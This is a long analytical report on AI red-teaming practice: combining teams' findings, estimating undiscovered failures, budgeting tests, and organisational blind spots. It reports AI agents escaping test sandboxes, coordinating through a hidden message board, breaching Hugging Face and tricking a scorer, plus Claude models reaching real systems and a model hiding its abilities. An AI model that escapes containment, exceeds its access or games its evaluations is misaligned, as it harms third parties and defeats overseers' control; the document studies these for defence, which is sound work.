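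Someone still has to choose the criteria. A program that scored only forbidden content would probably have missed GPT-4o's imitation of the user's voice. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement because red-teaming has no standard definition of success. A model can suggest new criteria, just as OpenAI's model suggested new goals, but people would have to check whether the suggestions describe real harms.

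None of these studies compared one team doing broader testing with several teams that had different objectives, so how far one can replace the other is a matter of judgement. Replacement is most plausible if the teams differ only in which rules of a shared policy they test, as Gemma's teams may have. A single pool of red-teamers with instructions like STAR's could cover those rules at least as deliberately, and the developer could still match raters to the subject, as STAR did by using medical professionals and fact-checkers for some of its rules. Replacement is least plausible for a data-theft team and an equal-treatment team, because they need different access and different ways of recognising a failure.

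A developer that can afford only one team could still use other teams' criteria. It could search the content team's transcripts for leaked personal details and compare the offers the chatbot made to different customers. This would cost much less than a new round of attacks, but would catch only the failures that the content team had happened to provoke.

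## How can findings from different teams be combined, and how many failures remain?

A developer with several red teams gets several lists of findings. The lists overlap, use different severity scales and sometimes describe the same failure in different words. The developer needs a single list to decide what to fix and to estimate how many failures no team has found.

### From several lists to one

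Every team should fill in the same record for each finding. Microsoft's template covers the system, actor, technique, weakness and impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues also record the steps that reproduce the attack. Where possible, they label each technique with a code from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacks on computer systems, or MITRE ATLAS, its counterpart for AI. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI's outside red-teamers usually submit their prompts and the model's replies with a category and a risk level. A developer that wants to learn from overlap between teams' findings should also record what the finder already knew about other teams' work.

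Suppose the airline's data-theft team reads the content-policy team's earlier report about customers who claim to be testing the chatbot, tries the same trick and sees a stranger's booking. One record can hold both findings:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Chatbot with access to bookings, version of 3 March |
| Actor and technique | A hostile user who claims to be testing the system |
| Steps | The full conversations |
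| Weakness | The chatbot believes unverified claims of authority |
| Impacts | A mild swear word; another passenger's booking |
| Frequency | 14 of 50 repeats |
| Severity | Low for the first impact, high for the second |
| Finders | Content-policy team; then data-theft team, after reading the first report |

The two reports belong together because they share a weakness, although their impacts are very different. A developer can count two reports as the same failure if one repair would stop both, which is how Musgrove matched reports about the hotel website. It is harder to predict what a repair will stop in an AI model, so the developer can match the reports provisionally, repair the weakness behind one attack, and then rerun the other attack.

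The teams also need a shared list of harms. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) uses a list with 314 categories at its most detailed level and has a program write attacks from the category names. But the list must leave room for new harms. When no existing policy covers a finding, OpenAI decides whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Microsoft's red team helps define new categories when models gain new abilities, such as persuasion. The record therefore needs a "none of these" option, and someone has to review those entries regularly.

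Wei and colleagues had experts score each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility. They gave severity a weight of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2, and called a combined score of 7 or more "high-severity". This can rank a moderate failure above a severe one. A failure that scores 5 on severity and 9 on everything else gets 7.4, while one that scores 10 on severity but is well known, narrow and hard to reproduce (say 1, 3 and 3) gets 5.4. Novelty matters to researchers, but it doesn't change the harm to a customer whose data leaks. It would be safer to rank by severity first and use the other scores to break ties.

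### Testing the repair

After a repair, the team should repeat the original attack many times. If the airline's attack worked in 14 of 50 tries before the repair and in none of 50 afterwards, the repair has clearly helped, but the attack could still work up to about 6% of the time. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 tries in which the attack never works.

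Retesting a prompt only in its original wording isn't enough, because a reworded version can be far more likely to produce a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 gives a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia about once in a million tries. They then had another model reword the question in 25 ways, without trying to trick Phi-4, and the estimate for the worst rewording was 19%.

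The retest should also include attacks from another team. *ARES* (2026) describes an automated method of finding and repairing weaknesses, and reports that the method's discovery rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3% after a repair. Both rounds used the same method, so the drop mainly shows that the model now resists that method. Many of the remaining failures were ambiguous cases, and the paper argues that removing them would make the model refuse too many harmless requests. The retest should therefore include harmless requests that resemble the attack.

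Finally, the developer can turn the finding into a structured evaluation for later models, as Anthropic has done. OpenAI's red-teamers found gaps in the image generator DALL-E 3 involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the red-teamers' prompts. A GPT-4 classifier checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused each forbidden prompt or rewrote it enough to comply with the policy.

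### Why an average success rate is meaningless

A single attack success rate is a poor summary of the teams' findings because it depends on how their results are combined and how many attempts each team makes. Suppose the content-policy team succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attacks, the data-theft team in 10 of 20, and the equal-treatment team finds a gap in one of four comparisons. The average of the three rates is 28%, while pooling the attempts gives 11%. If the content-policy team then sends another 1,000 weak prompts that all fail, the pooled rate falls to 5.5%, although the chatbot hasn't changed.

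Neither figure is the probability of anything that could happen to a customer. One team counts a single prompt as an attempt, another counts perhaps a day's work, and the third counts several hundred letters. Kaur points out that any success rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method as well as on the model. A team can compare its own rates for two versions of a model if it holds the other factors constant, but it can't compare its rates with another team's.

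Even a single team's success rate can mislead. Kaur imagines a procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. Despite the high success rate, a developer couldn't use the result to tell which kind of model they have. A procedure that succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones would be far more useful.

### A table of objectives and parts

A more informative summary lists the objectives against the parts of the system. The airline's might look like this, with hours of testing and the number of failures found:

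| Objective | Ordinary replies | Booking lookup | Uploaded documents | Vouchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 5 hours, 0 | 60 hours, 5 | 50 hours, 3 | Not tested |
| Content policy | 90 hours, 10 | Not tested | 20 hours, 2 | Not tested |
| Equal treatment | 20 hours, 1 | Not tested | Not tested | 80 hours, 4 |

The table makes gaps easy to see. For example, nobody has checked whether the chatbot leaks data while it handles vouchers, and five hours on ordinary replies is probably too little. A filled cell shows that a team has worked there, but not what share of the failures it found, because the total number of failures is unknown.

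A team can find no failures of a given type even when they exist. In Wei and colleagues' study, the three human experts found no cases of "chain-of-thought manipulation", while the automated search found five. In these cases, a model's visible reasoning is plausible but unsound. A coverage table based only on the experts' work would have marked this type as tested and free of failures.

One way to estimate a team's coverage is to plant failures in a copy of the system without telling the team. If the team finds 12 of 20 planted failures, its coverage of failures like those is about 60%. The estimate's accuracy for real failures depends on how closely the planted ones resemble them, and real failures are often harder to imagine and perhaps harder to find.

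### Estimating the total from the overlap

Capture-recapture comes from ecology. To count the fish in a pond, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. With two red teams, the estimated total is:

(found by A) × (found by B) / (found by both)

This works if the teams' misses are statistically independent. The earlier content and security teams, each of which misses a fifth of its own kind of failure and nine-tenths of the other, show what happens when they are not. With 50 failures of each kind, every round finds 45 on average:

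| | One round by each team | Two rounds by one team |
|---|---|---|
| Found in both rounds | 8 | 32.5 |
| Distinct failures found | 82 | 57.5 |
| Estimated total | 253 | 62 |
| Estimated number left | 171 | 5 |
| Actual number left | 18 | 42.5 |

Both estimates are badly wrong, one too high and the other too low. When the teams have opposite strengths, their small overlap makes it seem that many failures remain undiscovered. When one team repeats its work, it keeps finding the same easy failures, and the large overlap makes the search seem nearly finished. The second mistake is more dangerous because the developer might release a model with 42 unknown failures, believing that five remain.

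In general, the estimate is too low if the teams tend to miss the same failures (positive covariance between their miss probabilities) and too high if they tend to miss different ones (negative covariance). Errors in matching the teams' findings also distort the estimate. If the developer failed to recognise that three of the eight shared failures were shared, the estimate would rise from 253 to 405.

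Estimating each kind of failure separately removes the error in this example. The content team finds 40 content failures, the security team finds 5, and 4 are found by both, which gives an estimate of 40 × 5 / 4 = 50. The estimate for security failures is also 50, so the total is right. But the estimates are exact only because all failures of one kind are equally hard to find here. Small numbers are also a problem. Two rounds by the content team would have an average of half a security failure in common, so they would probably share none, and the formula would divide by zero.

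Software researchers have met the same difficulties in code inspection. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts capture-recapture models into four types. The simplest assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find and all testers are equally good, while the others allow for differences in the bugs, the testers, or both. The paper cites a review that found three estimators most effective, two of which allow for bugs of unequal difficulty. These methods need more than two lists, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors. It also reports that the main alternative, fitting a curve to the number of defects found over time, was less accurate.

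One of the better estimators, by the statistician Anne Chao, uses the number of failures that exactly one team found (*f*₁) and the number that exactly two found (*f*₂):

estimated total = failures found + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

The formula in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) has only the second term, which estimates the number of failures still missing. Two rounds by the content team and two by the security team would find 97 of the 100 failures in the example, and Chao's formula gives a total of 103. Four rounds by the content team alone would find 67, and the formula gives 80. An estimate of 80 is better than 62 but still too low, which is why statisticians treat the result as a lower limit. With only one round by each team, the formula gives 424, so it does not make up for having too few lists.

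### The chance of meeting a new failure

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, estimate the chance that the next user will encounter a defect nobody has reported. They argue that a count of remaining defects is the wrong basis for a release decision, since ten defects in an obscure menu would affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

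The paper uses an old estimate by I. J. Good, who credited it to Alan Turing. If users send *n* reports and *s* defects appear in exactly one report each, the estimated chance that the next report will be of a new defect is *s*/*n*. With 400 reports and 12 such defects, it is 3%. A defect reported only once was nearly missed, so many such defects suggest that others were missed altogether. The paper's model assumes that every report involves a defect, so the estimate applies only to reports of actual defects.

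The paper describes the estimate as a conservative upper bound, but this is true only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3%, slightly above the true average of 27.7%, but in individual samples it was at least as high as the true value only 53% of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a mathematical guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the error is at most about 26 percentage points for 400 reports and five points for 10,000. Typical errors are smaller, but a developer can't be sure in advance that theirs will be.

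The meaning of the estimate also depends on who sends the reports. Beta-test reports give an estimate that applies to users, while red-team reports give at best the chance that the next finding by the same teams, under the same briefs, will be new. Red-teamers also don't sample at random, since someone who has just found a good trick will usually try it again.

### Forecasting rare failures of language models

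Recent work on language models mostly estimates how often a known kind of failure will occur. These estimates matter because a model may answer billions of queries a day, and a developer can test only a tiny fraction of them.

A prompt that a model usually refuses may still occasionally produce a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each test prompt's chance of producing the failure. They take the ten prompts with the highest chances and fit a line that relates a transformed version of these chances to how rare such prompts are. They then extend the line to forecast the highest chance in a much larger set of prompts.

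Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts to get dangerous chemical or biological information, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler statistical method was too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one specific sentence, which is quicker to compute than the chance of any harmful answer. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, which would not hold for an attacker who adapts to the model.

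Angell and colleagues estimate the chance that a single prompt produces a harmful reply, with fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies much more often, and then correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. On five open-weight models, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate chances of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

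Testing each request only once can miss many failures. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo 3 7B, only 17.9% of requests produced a harmful reply at least once in 10,000 tries. Rater errors accumulate over so many tries and may account for part of the 74% and 17.9% figures.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses real traffic instead of attacks. It has a new model continue conversations that users had with an earlier one, and counts the failures. For six of nine categories of forbidden content, this predicted the failure rate after release better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did. Those six included all four categories whose rates changed by at least half, but only two of the five whose rates were more stable.

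These methods can help a developer rank the failures on its merged list by how often users will encounter them. The methods all need a rater that can recognise the failure, so they don't estimate how many kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

### Splitting a fixed budget

A developer can run a small trial with each team before committing most of its budget. Jones and colleagues tested this with two automated attackers, a cheap model and a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per attack. They used 100 to 1,000 attacks from each to forecast which would find the most effective attack on a fixed budget. Their forecasts were correct in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often the better choice. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time. A trial therefore seems most useful when the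 choice matters most, although this study compared each attacker's best single attack, not the number of distinct failures it found.

With several human teams, the developer could give each one round, merge the findings, and see what each team found that the others missed. The next round should go to the team that adds the most new findings per pound, weighted by severity. The cost should include the time raters spend confirming the team's findings. The developer also needs to keep some money for retests.

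In the content-and-security example, a budget of six rounds would have these results:

| Rounds for the content team | Rounds for the security team | Failures left, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 26.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 |

An even split is best here, but most of the gain comes from the security team's first round. A developer that doesn't know its teams' strengths should therefore be reluctant to leave any team out, even if it later gives one team most of the rounds.

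### When to stop

A team should stop, or change its method, when spending the money elsewhere would probably find more failures. For an automated attacker that often finds the same failure again, a formula by Good and Toulmin can forecast how many new failures would be found by doubling the work. The formula starts with the number of failures found once, subtracts the number found twice, adds the number found three times, and so on. If 30 failures were found once, 12 twice, 5 three times and 2 four times, the forecast is 30 − 12 + 5 − 2 = 21 new failures. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that the method performs well up to a doubling but can become unstable beyond it.

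Returns from adding attacks can fall quickly. When Wei and colleagues doubled the limit on their program's set of attacks from 1,000 to 2,000, the number of failures it found rose only from 47 to 49. This suggests that the program had exhausted its own methods, but not that the model had few failures left.

A steady success rate is also a poor guide to how many failures remain. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) tracked an automated attacker that learned as it went. By round 12, the variety of its attacks had fallen by 37% to 39% in three runs, while its success rate was still above the starting level. Changes in prompt length explained part of the fall, but the attacker had also shifted towards hypothetical scenarios. A developer that watched only the success rate would have missed the loss of variety and kept running similar attacks.

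Developers also tend to check results as they come in and stop testing when the numbers are good enough. This makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable, because checking after every batch gives developers many chances to stop on a lucky result. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers an estimate of the chance of unseen failures that, unlike Good and Turing's estimate, remains valid whenever the developer stops.

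For very rare and serious failures, it may be impractical to run enough clean tests. Kaur calculates how many clean tests would cut the odds of one failure rate, relative to a rate half as high, by a factor of ten. If the higher rate is 1%, 458 clean tests are enough. If it is one in 100,000, the same formula gives about 460,000. A team that is much more likely to succeed against an unsafe model than a safe one needs far fewer attempts, so a better method of attack would help more than a longer list of prompts. Kaur argues that if no such method exists, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

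## What do several internal teams still miss?

As the earlier arithmetic showed, a failure outside every team's objective will probably go undetected through several more rounds of testing by the same teams. Teams in one company can also share a mistaken assumption or a deadline, and the company may not act on what they find. The most detailed recent evidence comes from testing accidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026.

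### Failures between two teams' responsibilities

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to keep the models off the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly trying to find solutions to the test. Since May, agents that were supposed to work separately had also been leaving each other messages on an internal software service.

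OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff noticed parts of this several times:

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who dealt with the July outage were unaware of its significance |
| 27 June | An alert, which they traced to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
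| 5 July | An outage, and signs that someone had taken administrator control of the software service | Staff rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity involving credentials | Staff began stopping the tests, and the next day linked them to the attack on Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so the first three observations came early enough that the break-in could have been prevented. In early July, OpenAI's security team treated the compromised service as a security problem and closed the route it knew about, but the models were still inclined to look for another.

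OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to three things that rarely occur together: tasks that may have been impossible, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew agents away from their own goals. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. In a company with specialised teams, different people probably look after the test questions, the sandbox and the model's behaviour, and each could reasonably have judged their own part acceptable.

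A shared record of findings, like the one proposed earlier for red teams, might have brought the observations together. It might not have been enough, because someone also had to see why the message board mattered and have the authority to act. The staff who investigated on 27 June already knew about the board, and the on-call advice was still to let the test continue.

OpenAI's changes address both problems. It is specifying which teams must respond to misaligned behaviour and who may stop a test or restart it. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has also extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had covered many training runs and most internal coding but not these tests. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more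 than a day before the breach. But it improved the monitors with hindsight, so this result is weak evidence of how well they would catch an unfamiliar failure.

Anthropic's incidents involved a gap between two organisations. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. The models' instructions had described the tests as a simulation without internet access. Anthropic blamed misconfigured third-party test environments, but according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, it approached the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It suspended all its hacking tests on the day the review began and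 had identified all three incidents by the next day.

The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. Spot checks would probably have missed it, since someone reading 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. Anthropic needed a reason to look for this kind of failure, which another company's disclosure provided.

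It is harder to tell whether any red team was assigned to attack the test environment itself. None of the published objectives described earlier names it. Google's comes closest, since Brunner and colleagues expected a security red team to attack the infrastructure around a model in development. But a published objective only summarizes what a team does. OpenAI writes that it "had tested and validated this sandbox", without naming the team, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in another company's software. A competent red team could have missed those flaws, so the incident is not evidence that OpenAI's red teams had left the environment out.

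OpenAI now explicitly targets its research environments in red-teaming. It is developing tools that use its own models to test the security of these environments regularly, and it plans to move towards continuous automated red-teaming.

### Assumptions that colleagues share

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that the field tests models too much and the systems around them too little. They want red teams to question a system at seven stages, from the first idea to its retirement. A team would ask at the first stage whether the problem needs AI, and at the last stage what private data remains in the backups.

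The paper presents an argument without new data, and its criticism doesn't fit every developer. Microsoft's red team found a serious flaw in ordinary video software, and Google's AI Red Team works mostly on products. But the wider view would have been useful at OpenAI. Majumdar and colleagues ask red teams to examine the development environment, mainly because an outsider might tamper with its tools or software libraries. They separately ask teams to consider how agents behave together. In July 2026, the agents under test attacked the environment together, which combined the two concerns. Even a very broad list of objectives can therefore miss a risk that combines two of them.

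*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) examines how shared assumptions arise, using interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Ten worked for technology companies, including two at firms that sell red-teaming, and most of the rest were university researchers. More than half had under a year's experience, only two were women, and some participants recruited others. The interviews can show that a problem occurs, but not how common it is, and they are weak evidence about large American developers with several red teams.

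One participant thought that internal red-teamers know too much about how their colleagues trained a model. They look for bugs where the training suggests they will find them, which is also where the defenders expect them to look. This is plausible, but the participant was a university researcher and may have been describing other people's work. Another participant, an outside expert on a government project, recalled a manager telling the team to use their imaginations because engineers would already have fixed any attack described online. The team would therefore have missed any of those attacks that still worked.

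Bringing in specialists doesn't always help. An engineer on an AI therapy product told Ren and colleagues that psychologists had advised on its questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them, and some found the full-length versions stressful, so the company shortened them. The psychologists knew how patients respond to a therapist, but people responded differently to a chatbot.

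Some harms are also hard to see before release. A participant who tested weather and disaster alerts described a survey in which older users who had received one false alert were unlikely to trust the technology again. A red team can find the false alert, but it can't observe the loss of trust without following real users. When Ren and colleagues asked red-teamers whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague, such as teenagers or the platform's customers. The therapy company did better because it tested with real users and arranged for a counsellor to see those who showed signs of distress.

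Familiarity with a system has advantages too. The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' experiment did not expose one of the models that was hiding its abilities until they were allowed to train it, and a developer will grant that access more readily to its own staff than to strangers. It therefore makes sense to add people who don't know the system without removing those who do.

### Pressure from launch dates

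Eleven of the participants in Ren and colleagues' study said red-teaming starts after the software has been built, and four said it sometimes happens just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem is expensive and may delay the release.

In one case, red-teamers tested weather-prediction software. Managers at first liked the fake disaster warnings the team got the system to produce, and considered using them to promote the product on social media. The team then gained access to the systems behind the software and paused the weather sensors connected to it. The defenders couldn't repair the flaw because it lay in the design of the whole system. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. In another project, a red-teamer's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the defenders win, to save trouble later.

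A red team's small size can add to the pressure on its members. One government project set six junior red-teamers against 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. People in such positions can't easily insist on a delay, however good their evidence.

These accounts come from the red-teamers, and the managers might tell them differently. For instance, there could be a good reason to stop a team that is interfering with weather sensors. Launch pressure doesn't explain every missed warning either. OpenAI's account doesn't connect the June decision to let the test continue with a launch date, and the model that did most of the damage was never intended for release.

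Developers sometimes accept delays. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. The pause came after an attack on another company had become public, so it doesn't show that a private warning from a red team would have had the same effect. The decision to shelve Astra is better evidence, since the problems appeared in internal tests before release.

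Adding another internal team does little to help with a deadline that applies to all of them, as the earlier example of a launch date showed. Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, when changes take less work and asking for them causes less resentment. OpenAI's requirement that a model pass certain tests before staff may use it is a step in this direction.

### Findings that change no decision

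A red team can also find a real failure that the company then doesn't fix. A red-teamer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that regulators were unlikely to single out one company when violations were common. She said her company would therefore "aim to be the second least" compliant in AI safety. She thought being the safest would make the product worse for customers. A company with this attitude will fix the failures that might attract a regulator's attention and leave the rest, however many teams report them.

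The brief can have the same effect. Two participants tested chatbots against lists of forbidden words, one of which had four to five thousand terms. At one social media company, four team members each took a share of the list, and their discussions didn't go beyond it. A harmful reply that contained none of the words would have fallen outside their task.

The work can also wear people down. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support to staff who reviewed disturbing material. At one of them, men who found AI-generated pornography upsetting moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Ren and colleagues don't measure how this affected the findings, but a team that keeps losing people will also lose their knowledge of past failures.

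An outsider can rarely tell whether a finding changed anything. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six early exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and the first two versions of Claude. Several had vague aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, and there was no standard for reporting the results. Only half led to published examples of harmful behaviour. The paper warned that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater".

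They also drew up questions for developers to answer. Before the exercise, a developer should state what level of risk it would accept and why it chose one vulnerability over another. Afterwards, it should name the person responsible for the repair and explain how it will hold that person to account. Developers now publish much longer safety documents than they did then, but Google answers almost none of these questions in its sentence about the Gemma red teams.

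A developer that doesn't publish its decisions may still have acted on its red teams' findings. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, and some findings are too dangerous to publish. But a developer could still report how many serious findings it had, how many it fixed before release, and who accepted the risk of the rest, which would reveal little to an attacker.

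### What outsiders can add

Members of an outside red team haven't absorbed the company's habits and don't depend on it for promotion. Using one helps more with shared assumptions than with pressure, because an outside firm may want the developer's business again. In Ren and colleagues' study, the two people who described pressure to let the defenders win both worked for outside testing firms. A contractor who may publish findings or take them to a regulator is in a stronger position to resist such pressure. Two university researchers said that people in their field often report directly to the regulators of the models they test, something companies largely avoid doing.

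Public exercises add a much wider range of people, some of whom have experienced the harms in question. They can also have the same people test several companies' models, as the 2023 event at DEF CON did. But Feffer and colleagues found that crowds with little time concentrate on easy attacks, so harder risks "may remain completely untested". Participants also normally see only what a customer would see, so they could find that a chatbot insults people with a certain accent, but they couldn't have discovered the message board inside OpenAI.

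A government institute can compare models from rival companies without a commercial interest in any of them. It may also know about threats that it can't share with a company's staff. The UK's AI Security Institute showed the value of independent testing with its simulated attacks on GPT-6 Astra's restraint, described earlier. But an institute needs the developer's agreement to get access, unless a law requires the developer to provide it.

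Outsiders can also investigate after something has gone wrong. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They took no payment from OpenAI for the work, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board. The agents developed a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it. An internal team could have found this too, but the public would have had to trust the company's account.

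OpenAI decided what the investigators would examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they examined as 7 to 13 July, while a summary by Wijk and colleagues gives 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out late May, when staff first saw the message board. The investigators were therefore in a poor position to explain why that observation didn't lead to action, which is arguably the most important question for anyone who runs several internal teams. METR has since called for independent root cause investigations in which investigators can search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

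In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to match this. An evaluator who is there all year could notice a warning like the one in May before any harm follows, and could tell people outside if the company ignored it. Another internal team could also notice the warning, but could not credibly report to outsiders that the company had ignored it. How much the pledges achieve will depend on whether the evaluators can choose what to examine, including test environments and training, and whether they can publish without the company's approval. If OpenAI sets the limits as it did in July, the evaluators could easily miss the next failure between two teams.

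Embedded evaluators may also come to think like their hosts. After a year at the company, they will know the systems better but may have stopped asking why everyone trusts the sandbox. Replacing some of them every few months would bring in new assumptions, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.
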